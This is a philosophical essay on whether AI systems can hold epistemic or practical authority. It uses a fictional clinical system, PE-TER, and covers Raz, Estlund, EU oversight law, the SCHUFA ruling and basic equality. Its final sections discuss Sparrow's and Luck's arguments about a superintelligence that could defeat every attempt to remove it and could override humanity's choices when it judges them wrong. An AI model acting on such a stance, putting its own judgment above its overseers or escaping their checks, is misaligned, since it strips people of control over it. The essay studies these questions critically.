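Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority. On some accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. Rico Hauswald favours a functional account, on which it is enough to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Mizrahi (2025) reports in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that Hauswald would revise the standard notion of epistemic authority so that it can cover large language models, the systems behind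 chatbots. Mizrahi replies that if these models cannot take responsibility or be held accountable, they cannot be authorities.

Mizrahi's reply seems limited, because a thermometer cannot take responsibility either, yet people rightly believe it over their own guess about the temperature. Jäger notes that people speak of instruments and theories as having authority, though he thinks this probably derives from the authority of their makers. Accountability matters more when someone has to answer for a decision than when she is working out what is true.

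*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise. According to a University of Zurich summary, IBME's *New Publication*, such systems can have at most a weak form of authority in certain contexts. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, criticises the strategy of revising human concepts to fit AI, including Hauswald's version, because it does little to solve the important questions. This criticism is fair where deference is concerned, since the 11% figure would be the same whether or not anyone called the system an authority. The word matters only if it is taken to justify replacement, which needs a separate argument.

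### Conditions for disagreeing with a medical system

In 2022, the philosophers Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel proposed conditions for "meaningful disagreement" between physicians and diagnostic AI. They first separate disagreements from errors using three breast-cancer cases, of which only the third is a real disagreement. In the first case, the physician records the wrong treatment history and the system has the right one, so the conflict comes from her mistake. In the second, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. In the third, the physician sees no cancer and the system detects an early stage. She can understand how it reached that result and is not certain enough to reject it outright.

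The disagreement is meaningful only if the system's suggestion is reasonable and the physician can understand how it came about. She must also recognise the limits of her own knowledge. Kempt and his co-authors hold that she may then break the tie and has a "prerogative to be wrong", because she bears the responsibility. But she owes reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion, just as she would for rejecting a colleague's second opinion.

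A doctor who fears blame for contradicting a more competent AI system may stop proposing risky diagnoses, such as those of rare diseases. Or she may let the system go first and adjust her own diagnosis to match, so that no disagreement appears. Both habits would waste whatever she knows that the system doesn't.

If PE-TER shows Dr. Parker how similar patients fared on a full dose, she can see why it recommends one. Since she also has reasons against it, namely the patient's kidney disease, past bleeding and worries, she may choose monitoring instead, but she should explain why. If PE-TER displays only "full dose", she can't tell whether it judged the past bleeding minor or didn't consider it. This uncertainty is also a weakness in the proposal, because a doctor often can't tell a disagreement from a malfunction until someone has investigated.

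Having the prerogative to be wrong does not make a doctor's judgement more accurate. If she had no special information, she would be wrong in 89% of the cases where she overruled the 95%-accurate system. Kempt and his co-authors base the prerogative on her moral responsibility rather than her accuracy, so it belongs with the arguments about who has the right to decide.

### Different disagreements need different responses

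Pozzi and colleagues argue against any single rule for clinician-AI disagreement. Always deferring to the AI would mean treating accuracy as the only thing that matters in medicine. Guidelines that let people overrule a system "when necessary" don't specify when that is, and overruling can do harm. At Alton Towers, a British theme park, a person overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system, and the resulting crash seriously injured five people. Kempt and Nagel had proposed in a separate paper that any disagreement over a diagnosis should trigger a second doctor's opinion. Pozzi and colleagues object that this could delay urgent treatment and that the second doctor might recommend a third option.

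Another objection to the second-opinion rule is that it treats agreement as safe. A doctor and a system can agree for different reasons and both be wrong, and their agreement may make the doctor more confident in the mistake.

They would have the doctor look for the source of the disagreement instead of following a rule. Dr. Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, since she can see that the patient is stable. If the system can use that information, she could enter it and run the system again. The two may also have the same evidence but weigh it differently. If PE-TER gives little weight to the past bleeding, she could check how patients with a similar history did on the drug. Even if they agree on the evidence and the odds, their recommendations may reflect different priorities or levels of acceptable risk, which more data would not resolve.

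Finding the source of the disagreement also gives the doctor more options than insisting on her view or deferring. She can repeat a test, gather more evidence, change the dose or refer the patient to a specialist. Pozzi and colleagues are right that rules for deciding only whose judgment prevails obscure these options, but their advice gives a busy doctor little guidance on which to choose. A compromise isn't automatically safer. If the full dose is best, a short course may expose the patient to some of the bleeding risk while providing too little protection. Splitting the difference with a party that is far more reliable on the facts repeats the error of applying the Equal Weight View to a superior.

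### Facts, aims and acceptable risk

Whether to prevent a clot at a higher risk of bleeding depends partly on a question of fact, whether the clot will grow, but also on what the patient wants to avoid and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dr. Parker and PE-TER both estimate that giving a full dose to 100 patients like this one would prevent two dangerous clots and cause three major bleeds. The dose is then worth giving only if a dangerous clot is more than one and a half times as bad as a major bleed. Even perfect predictions of both outcomes would not show whether it is.

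A person can test which kind of disagreement she is in by asking whether it would remain if both parties accepted the same predictions. If it would, at least part of it is about aims or risk. PE-TER's recommendation combines a forecast with a trade-off that someone built into the system, so Dr. Parker may think she is disputing the forecast when she is disputing the trade-off.

There is a serious case that greater competence extends to aims as well. People are often wrong about what will matter to them, and a system that had followed thousands of patients might be able to identify which choices they later regretted. It might predict this patient's choice better than her doctor. It might also detect that Dr. Parker, for no good reason, accepts a risk of bleeding in one patient that she refuses in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a disagreement over what to do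 can be restated as one over whether a claim such as "We should do X" is true. If such claims can be true, some parties may be better than others at judging them, and an AI system could be among the better judges.

The first objection to the argument from track record is that it needs answers someone can check, and there is no checkable answer to how much bleeding is worth risking to avoid a clot. Pozzi and colleagues note that without an objective baseline for acceptable risk, disagreement is inevitable. They add that accuracy is a poor fit even for treatment recommendations, which is why they speak of PE-TER's "performance". Even if a system correctly predicted a patient's choice, it would be predicting *her* aims, and she could still change her mind.

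Both answers seem partly right. Many mistakes about aims come from mistakes about facts, such as how unpleasant a treatment is or how people adapt to it, and a system can know more about those facts. It can also point out inconsistencies. But once the facts are clear and the person's aims are consistent, a better forecasting record is no further reason to think the system is right about the trade-off. Dr. Parker has no special authority on the trade-off either. Her medical training makes her a better judge of clots than most of her patients, but it doesn't tell her how much this patient minds the risk of bleeding, which she can find out by asking.

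Suspending judgment can end some disagreements about facts, but it does not settle what to do. The encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who cannot decide between surgery and medication because the evidence is evenly balanced. She may reasonably have no opinion about which is better, but she is not operating while she suspends judgment.

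## Who has the right to decide

When Dr. Parker and PE-TER still disagree after comparing their evidence, Kempt and his co-authors would let the physician decide the patient's treatment, even if she decides wrongly, because she bears the responsibility. Others think the right to decide should sometimes go to whoever decides better. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of when that should happen.

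### Raz's account of authority

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer is the *service conception*, on which authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two conditions of legitimacy:

- Under the *normal justification thesis*, a person must conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway by trying to follow the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
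- Under the *independence condition*, the matter must be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

Raz accepted that these conditions are not always sufficient. He also held that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, which he called the *dependence thesis*. Under the *pre-emption thesis*, a legitimate directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh, so the person no longer weighs them herself.

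Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina after weighing the members' reasons for and against them. The ban gives a member a reason to leave her slide at home and also a reason not to act on her own arguments for bringing it. Raz calls a reason not to act on other reasons *exclusionary*. Such a reason defeats even weighty reasons, but only within the board's remit. The member may still think the ban is silly, because pre-emption governs what she does, whereas deference on a question of fact would require her to change her mind.

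People must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they often can. A member may be unable to compare the value of a better-run marina with the value of deciding for herself, and it may be vague what the right reasons support.

### PE-TER under Raz's conditions

For most doctors, PE-TER fails the normal justification thesis because it performs only about as well as they do. A junior doctor might still do better by following it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), on generative AI in lawmaking, notes that authority holds over particular people and within a particular scope. Whether PE-TER has authority therefore depends on the person and the kind of decision. For example, if it made far fewer mistakes than doctors in adjusting a dose to a patient's weight and kidney function, it might have authority over them in that task.

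| Decision | Does following PE-TER improve the result? | Is a good result more important than deciding for oneself? | Does PE-TER have authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the dose of a drug the patient has accepted | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Yes |
| Dr. Parker's choice between the drug and monitoring | No | Yes | No |
| A junior doctor's choice between the drug and monitoring | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
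| The patient's decision whether to accept the drug | Perhaps | No | No |

The independence condition protects the patient much more than the doctor. Funer and Wiesing argue that physicians' freedom to decide exists to serve the patient's health. If they are right, Dr. Parker has little claim to choose a worse treatment just to make the choice her own. The patient does have a claim to make their own choice, even a worse one, and would still have it if PE-TER could predict everything they would later regret.

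The dependence thesis would count against PE-TER if its maker had tuned it to favour an expensive drug, because the company's profit is not one of the patient's reasons. But Placani notes that an authority may take some account of administrative needs, so PE-TER could round doses to the sizes that the pharmacy stocks.

If PE-TER has authority over doses, Dr. Parker should stop adjusting them by feel for weak kidneys, because PE-TER's doses already account for that. But she often can't see what a dose accounts for, so she can't tell which of her reasons the directive replaces. Quigley, writing about obedience to the state, proposes a milder alternative to full pre-emption, an automatic but defeasible habit of obeying, and argues that it is likely to produce better outcomes. For Dr. Parker, this would mean giving PE-TER's dose without rethinking it unless something looked wrong.

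She must also be able to know that PE-TER meets the conditions. If the company has replaced the software and she can't find out whether the old record applies to the new version, she isn't justified in treating PE-TER as an authority, even if it happens to be the better judge.

PE-TER may not be able to give directives at all. Raz holds that an authority creates duties by expressing an intention to do so, and *The Service Conception* quotes his view that such a duty is "in some sense owed to the right-holder". It is unclear whether PE-TER has intentions, and few people would say that Dr. Parker wrongs it by ignoring its dose. Star and Delmas's *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* discusses Stephen Darwall's rival "second-personal" account, which makes this problem worse because it ties authority to people's accountability to one another.

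A hospital can avoid the problem by ordering its doctors to use PE-TER's doses. The hospital is then the authority, and PE-TER is its tool. Raz's conditions apply to the hospital's policy, and doctors who think the policy is bad can complain to the hospital.

### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone authority over others. He calls the opposite inference the expert/boss fallacy. He is arguing against *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know most. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do, but he holds that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that people can reasonably dispute who the experts are. For example, a ruling group chosen for its education might share biases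 that nobody has identified.

Such disputes are easier to settle for a machine that reads scans than for a class of wise rulers, because people can check the machine's readings against later tests. They are much harder to settle when the question is how to weigh the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding. Estlund's argument also concerns rule that people cannot easily escape, so it applies more strongly to a benefits office that follows a system's scores than to a doctor whose patient can refuse the drug.

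Raz does not commit the fallacy in its simplest form, since under the independence condition someone who knows better can still lack authority. But where that condition is met, his account bases authority mainly on better results. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* likewise argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. If an AI system wrote better tax laws than a parliament, these critics could still deny that its laws were binding.

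In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), John Danaher applied Estlund's worry to rule by algorithms, which he called *algocracy*. He argued that people affected by public decisions should be able to take part in making them and to understand how officials reach them. Algorithms may produce better results, which gives governments a reason to rely on them, but as the algorithms grow more complex, fewer people can follow or influence the decisions. Danaher considered both resisting such systems and accommodating them, for instance by improving people's ability to understand them. He concluded that neither response was likely to succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

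Explaining each output would address only part of this worry. A patient could understand exactly how PE-TER weighs clots against bleeding and still ask who chose that balance. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that the right people must exercise power, as well as using it for the right purposes and in the right way. The more pervasive and important an institution is, the more authority over it needs to come from the people it serves. By that standard, a few employees of private companies lack suitable authority to shape society through the algorithms they design.

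### When lives depend on the result

The opposing view is that accuracy can matter more than who decides. Alex John London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that medical knowledge is often incomplete, so being able to explain a result can be less important than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. Doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone knew why they worked.

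Over 1,000 scans, the doctor in the earlier illustration would make 300 errors and the AI system 50. A patient whose clot the doctor missed could reasonably complain that the hospital had a much more accurate AI system and didn't use it. Replying that a human had made the decision would be a poor answer.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) distinguishes this kind of defence from legitimacy. Showing that a decision was permissible or even correct does not show that the decision-maker followed a proper procedure or had the authority to make it. This distinction is sound, but it does not resolve the case of the patient with the missed clot.

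People who hold the right to decide can often delegate, and greater accuracy is a reason to do so. A patient can choose the more accurate reader, and a hospital can assign it the job on terms that the hospital may later change. Accuracy and the right to decide conflict when the person who holds the right refuses to delegate. A doctor's refusal out of professional pride deserves little weight, since doctors hold the right for their patients' benefit, but a patient's refusal should stand even when it is probably a medical mistake.

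Accuracy is a weaker reason to let an AI system decide when the dispute is about aims. A system that ranks patients for a scarce treatment could predict survival very accurately, but that would not show that survival should determine who goes first.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving a decision to an AI system can wrong a person even when the system's verdict is correct. Her cases involve high stakes and an existing relationship, such as that of a judge to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. She leaves aside weapons and self-driving cars, where there is often no time for a person to take over. Her argument has four steps:

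1. Every person is entitled to *recognition respect*, which is the respect due to someone simply as a moral agent.
2. In a life-altering decision, recognition respect requires somebody to take responsibility for applying a judgment to this particular person, with an awareness of what it will mean for that person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
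4. Leaving the decision to the system therefore denies the person recognition, even if human experts would have reached the same verdict.

Susienka thinks the practice also harms those who hand over their decisions. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence in person has an occasion to ask whether the law is just. If judges and citizens stop making such decisions, they may lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society, and democracy depends on that habit.

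One of Susienka's supporting arguments goes too far. She objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But Dr. Parker's knowledge that kidney disease makes bleeding more likely also comes from other patients, and she would be careless to ignore it. Susienka's objection supports only the narrower claim that people are entitled to have someone consider their own circumstances. A system with enough information could do some of that, though in Susienka's view it could not take responsibility for the result.

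Susienka accepts that a defendant might reasonably prefer a fair machine to a biased judge, and would not prevent people from having AI judges if they want them. This seems to imply that the person judged can waive the right to a human decision. However, waivers would not resolve her worry about society, because each one leaves human judges with less practice.

Susienka also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and wants public deliberation to determine where people should have a right to a human decision. This leaves open how much accuracy should be given up for the sake of recognition. Recognition would hardly justify 250 extra errors in every 1,000 scans. But when a patient has to be told that further treatment is pointless, a doctor can rely on a system's forecast and still take responsibility for the decision and explain it in person.

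### The human who only signs

Suppose a court's AI system recommends a 12-year sentence, and experienced judges would have chosen the same one. A judge with forty cases that day signs the order without opening the file. By Susienka's standard, the judge wrongs the defendant, because she passes on the system's conclusion without making it her own. By signing, she also misleads him into thinking that a judge considered his case.

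If the judge reads the file, agrees with the AI system's recommendation and explains the sentence to the defendant, he still gets 12 years, but someone has taken moral responsibility for the decision. The signed order would look the same if she had done none of this.

The argument is harder to apply to a conscientious judge who reads every file and feels the gravity of every sentence, but always follows the system because she assumes that it knows best. Susienka would probably object that this judge suppresses her own judgment. She still takes each case seriously, but she lacks control over the result, since she would have signed a bad recommendation too. Conversely, a callous judge who decides every case alone has full control but may never acknowledge the defendant as a person.

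Susienka doubts that adding a human signature would protect people's dignity, partly because reviewers face pressure to conform. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning that such reviewers risk becoming "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control. The designers of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, did not intend it to be used on its own, but she writes that it frequently has been.

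### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

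These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The National Law Review places AI used in employment, education and credit assessment in the stand-alone group, and medical devices in the product group. A real PE-TER would therefore probably fall under the 2028 date.

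Under Article 14, a doctor who formally decides could still approve every recommendation, even on a screen that met all the design requirements. The article requires the provider to make disagreement possible, but the doctor doesn't have to reach her own view. Courts might read the law more strictly, since oversight has to be effective and a hospital that allows 30 seconds per case hardly gives its doctors the necessary support.

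### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

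An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision, so that none is solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

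The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse credit in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because they could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies, whether or not the person affected complains.

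The court based its ruling on what happens in practice rather than on who formally makes the decision. It treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the same score might have been only advice.

If doctors gave a full dose in almost every case where PE-TER recommended one, a patient could argue by analogy that PE-TER had made the decision. If the argument succeeded, the hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because PE-TER uses health data. The analogy might not succeed, because the Court stressed the gap that can arise when three parties are involved, and a hospital that runs PE-TER itself may be both the producer and the user of the recommendation. But DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection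 commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies, because organisations often use them to prepare decisions.

A high rate of agreement also doesn't show whether doctors are checking PE-TER's recommendations. Doctors who check every recommendation and nearly always find it sound would agree about as often as doctors who never check. The right to human intervention has a similar weakness. If a patient contests a decision, a second doctor can approve it after reading only PE-TER's output, which counts as human intervention even though the doctor hasn't reconsidered the case.

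Article 22 may change. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that, under a European Commission proposal, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a compromise text under discussion in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### The last word and real authority

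In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss has formal authority but learns enough to choose for herself only with probability E. Her subordinate learns enough with probability e. When only the subordinate is informed, the boss accepts his proposal because their interests overlap enough to make this better than choosing blindly. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

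Suppose Dr. Parker can form her own well-founded view in one case out of ten, and PE-TER always has a recommendation. PE-TER then effectively decides 90% of cases, although she signs every order. A stronger legal right to override it would not change this, because the formula depends only on who is informed, but a smaller caseload might help a lot. The model also assumes that the boss knows when she is uninformed. Dr. Parker may not know this if she mistakes PE-TER's summary for her own view of the case.

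For a person with the right to decide, having real authority means that her own judgment determines the result. That requires more than an override button and enough time to use it:

- She needs evidence that does not come through the system, or a way to check the evidence that does.
- She has to keep practising the decision without the system, since she can't correct it with skills she has lost.
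- She must be able to question the options and trade-offs built into the system. If the screen never offers monitoring, she has the last word only on which drug to give.
- Accepting a recommendation should not be much safer for her than rejecting it. If the hospital investigates only the doctors who contradicted PE-TER, approval protects her career whether or not it helps the patient.

Having to give reasons can also make rejection harder. Kempt and his co-authors are right that a doctor owes reasons for rejecting a sensible suggestion from an AI system, but a hospital that asks for reasons only when she rejects one will encourage her to approve. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where she agreed.

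These requirements can conflict with accuracy. A doctor who regularly decides without PE-TER so that she keeps her skills will make some mistakes that it would have prevented. Real authority probably does not justify those mistakes when she adjusts doses. It is more likely to justify them when she chooses the treatment, where PE-TER is no better than she is and the patient's own wishes matter.

A hospital's rules state who makes the final decision, but a doctor's real authority depends on whether they would have rejected the AI system's recommendation if it had been bad. Researchers could test this by putting some deliberately wrong recommendations into simulated cases and counting how many the doctors reject. The count would probably overstate how many they would reject in practice, since doctors who know they are in a simulation may check more carefully than they do on an ordinary shift.

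## Equality and domination between people and AI systems

Under Raz's test, an AI system that calculates doses better than Dr. Parker might have authority over her doses, but that would not make it her superior in any wider sense. Surgeons know far more about surgery than their patients do, and hardly anyone concludes that the patients' lives matter less. Philosophers use the term *basic equality* for the idea that people have the same moral standing however much their abilities differ. It is hard to explain why this is true, and the usual explanation is based on differences between humans, which may be small compared with the differences AI could bring.

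### Equality as a threshold

Whatever ability gives people their moral standing, some have more of it than others. If it is the ability to reason, better reasoners would seem to count for more. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, discusses this "variations objection" and reports wide agreement that one of the most promising answers is to base equality on a *range property*, which something either has or lacks, even though the features underlying it come in degrees.

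John Rawls, who introduced the term "range property" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave the example of points inside a circle. They lie in different places, but none is more inside the circle than any other. Rawls thought that everyone who has at least a minimal sense of justice and a minimal ability to form a conception of a good life has a claim to equal justice. Jeremy Waldron's *One Another's Equals* (2017) bases equality on a wider set of capacities, including reason, moral agency and love.

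A problem for this view is that anyone can draw the line wherever they like. An aristocrat could draw it just below the aristocracy and declare everyone above it equal. Defenders of basic equality therefore need a reason to ignore the differences above their own line. Ian Carter argues that respecting people means treating them as *opaque*, so others should not examine and grade the capacities of anyone who meets the minimum. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), he accepts that the underlying differences are real, but claims that people construct one another's moral and political status and should base it on the range property alone.

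A benefits office that used an AI system to estimate applicants' intelligence, and gave the less intelligent ones fewer choices, would fail to show opacity respect even if every estimate were accurate. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguishes a version of this duty that binds only the state from one that also requires individuals not to grade each other's basic capacities. The difference matters for AI because private companies could do much of the grading. If the duty binds only the state, a company would not breach it by having its chatbot estimate how well each user reasons and adjust its arguments to match.

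### Beings above the human range

Rawls's condition for equal justice sets a minimum but no maximum, unlike the circle he uses to illustrate it, which has an outer edge. A being that reasoned a thousand times better than any human would meet the condition just as people do, and would be their equal. The threat to equality is that, if one threshold separates people from animals, a second, higher one might separate some superior being from people.

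In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan rejected the possibility of a moral status higher than personhood. On his view, personhood is a threshold, so making a person cleverer does not raise her moral status. A critic could reply that beings below a threshold would struggle to imagine it, as a dog would struggle to understand why people have rights. But this shows at most that people can't rule out a higher status, and gives them no reason to believe in one.

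McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* examines whether common beliefs about the moral status of animals, fetuses and people with severe cognitive limitations are consistent. He thinks the prospect of cognitive enhancement makes some inconsistencies worse, though it may also help explain why people are *inviolable*, meaning others may not sacrifice them for a greater good. Many people would kill an animal to save several humans but would not kill a human to save several others. If they justify this by the human's greater capacities, a being with capacities far greater than ours could perhaps justify sacrificing humans in the same way. Someone can avoid this conclusion by treating inviolability as a range property, which everyone above a certain threshold has equally, but then needs a reason for setting the threshold where it is.

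Both debates are about enhanced humans, who would clearly be conscious and have interests, whereas AI systems may not. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, assume that current systems and their near successors have no subjective experience, and Reinecke and Earp assume that they therefore have no interests or moral status. If this is right, PE-TER has no place on the scale of moral standing, even if it is a better diagnostician than every living doctor. Any inequality it brings must then come from how people live with it or from the people who run it.

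### Who is above whom

Relational equality concerns how people stand in relation to one another. Elizabeth Anderson defended this ideal in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) against philosophers who thought equality was mainly about compensating people for bad luck. She described unequal societies, in a passage quoted by the technology-ethics think tank IEET, as ones where people of higher rank thought themselves entitled to use violence on their inferiors, exclude them from social life, treat them with contempt and make them obey.

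Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) analyses social hierarchy as inequality of power, authority and regard. He thinks an inequality is less objectionable when those below can easily leave, when it covers only a small part of life, or when those above have to answer to them. He objects specifically to being beneath another *person*, so a blizzard that keeps someone indoors for a week doesn't make her its inferior.

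If an AI system is like the blizzard in this respect, the patient can be inferior only to the people behind it. Earp and colleagues call human-AI relationships "layered", because a provider usually shapes everything that passes between the user and the system. After one update, the companion chatbot Replika stopped returning its users' sexual advances, and some users said this hurt them. They had treated the chatbot as a partner, while a company decided how it would behave. In the same way, a patient whose treatment depends on PE-TER is in the power of the hospital and of the company that sells the system.

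But the system might have nobody in charge of it. Suppose a benefits office's system has become too complicated for the staff to predict or correct, and the office keeps using it because payments would stop without it. The staff have no more control over it than the claimants do. On Kolodny's account, it is hard to say whose inferiors the claimants are. They have lost power without anyone else gaining rank over them, which could be worse for them than an ordinary hierarchy because there is no official to persuade or replace.

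Philip Pettit's theory of domination may fit this case better. Pettit allows that a corporation can dominate people, though it has no feelings or life of its own. If domination requires only an agent that can interfere in people's choices, an AI system might qualify on the thin account of agency that Schmidt and Loidolt use. It could then dominate people whether or not it has moral standing.

AI can also make people unequal to one another. An insurer with a very capable system could win nearly every dispute with patients who had no such system, even if the system did only what the insurer asked. Equal treatment may also become harder to recognise. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that citizens facing a vastly more capable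 system might be unable to tell whether it was treating them as equals, even if it was.

### Sparrow's argument

Pettit thinks a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with her, contrary to a common view of liberty. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies his theory to AI, quotes his image of a doorkeeper who could easily close, jam or hide a door. A person subject to such a doorkeeper is not free, even if every door is open. On this account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is *arbitrary* when the person subject to it has no reliable control over it, so even wise and kind interference can be arbitrary.

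The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that, if people were lucky, machines might decide to keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later welcomed the idea. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be a disaster even if the machines were friendly. His argument concerns a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more intelligent than any human. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs it, and the steps are roughly these:

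1. People should want to be free.
2. Freedom requires non-domination, so people should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, whether or not it ever interferes.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have this capacity.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The dispute is mostly about whether friendliness could make step 4 false. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A system might ask people what they want before acting, as a good government does, but citizens can remove a government that fails to persuade them, whereas a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to remove it. Sparrow also doubts that engineers could build a system that could never want to harm people, or that a system limited in this way would be a genuine agent.

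He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", under which people are free if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on a superintelligence's goodwill would have a strong reason to flatter it, much as pets please their owners.

### Luck's reply

Luck tests the argument by applying it to God. He defines God minimally, as a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly superintelligence. Such a being could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could control it, overthrow it or look it in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, people should also want God not to exist. Anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe in one, has to reject some step of the argument.

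The comparison also weakens Sparrow's point about agency. A perfectly good God can't want to do evil, yet philosophers of religion usually regard God as an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too. Perhaps a superintelligence that was unable to want to harm people could also be an agent.

Luck then rejects step 1, at least as a demand for as much freedom as possible. He describes two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one future, the system cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the system can do so when that is right, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although the system in it dominates humanity.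 Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, as much as they can have while something can still interfere for the right reasons.

Luck draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus's work on family life to argue that domination is sometimes permissible, though he doesn't claim that adults are like children. Gheaus argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. She wants the least dominating arrangement that still gives children these goods. Luck adds that preventing a wrong is not always worth the loss of freedom. Stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette is worth limiting the parent's freedom, but stopping a slightly harsh scolding isn't.

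Luck is right that freedom can be worth giving up for something more important, such as the lives of everyone in the galaxy. But he stipulates that the system in his story is right. If a mistaken system stopped decent humans, they would think it was wrong and be unable to do anything about it, just like decadent humans stopped by a good system. In Luck's comparison with God, God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to establish a machine's goodness from its behaviour. Parents are also a limited precedent, since other adults can intervene against them and children grow up.

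Luck and Sparrow disagree less than they first appear to. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would reduce freedom, and he isn't confident that it would be the kind of agent that can dominate anyone. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should give up some freedom for what the machine offers. They still disagree about how much the lost freedom should count against those benefits.

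### Power that people can check

Another reply accepts Pettit's account of freedom and denies that capability alone is enough for domination. Ten neighbours acting together could lock anyone on their street in a cellar, but they don't dominate the other residents, because the police would come and the neighbours would go to prison. Pettit thinks a state can likewise pass and enforce laws without dominating its citizens, provided they share control over it equally.

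By this standard, PE-TER's abilities need not make it dominate anyone, even if it becomes much better than Dr. Parker at choosing treatments. Its power is under control if the hospital can see what it does and would actually stop it when patients object with good reason. Sparrow's conclusion follows for a superintelligence because he assumes that it would defeat every check. His argument depends mostly on that assumption, which is common in writing about superintelligence. The harder cases are systems between PE-TER and a superintelligence, for which a check exists but nobody knows whether it would work.

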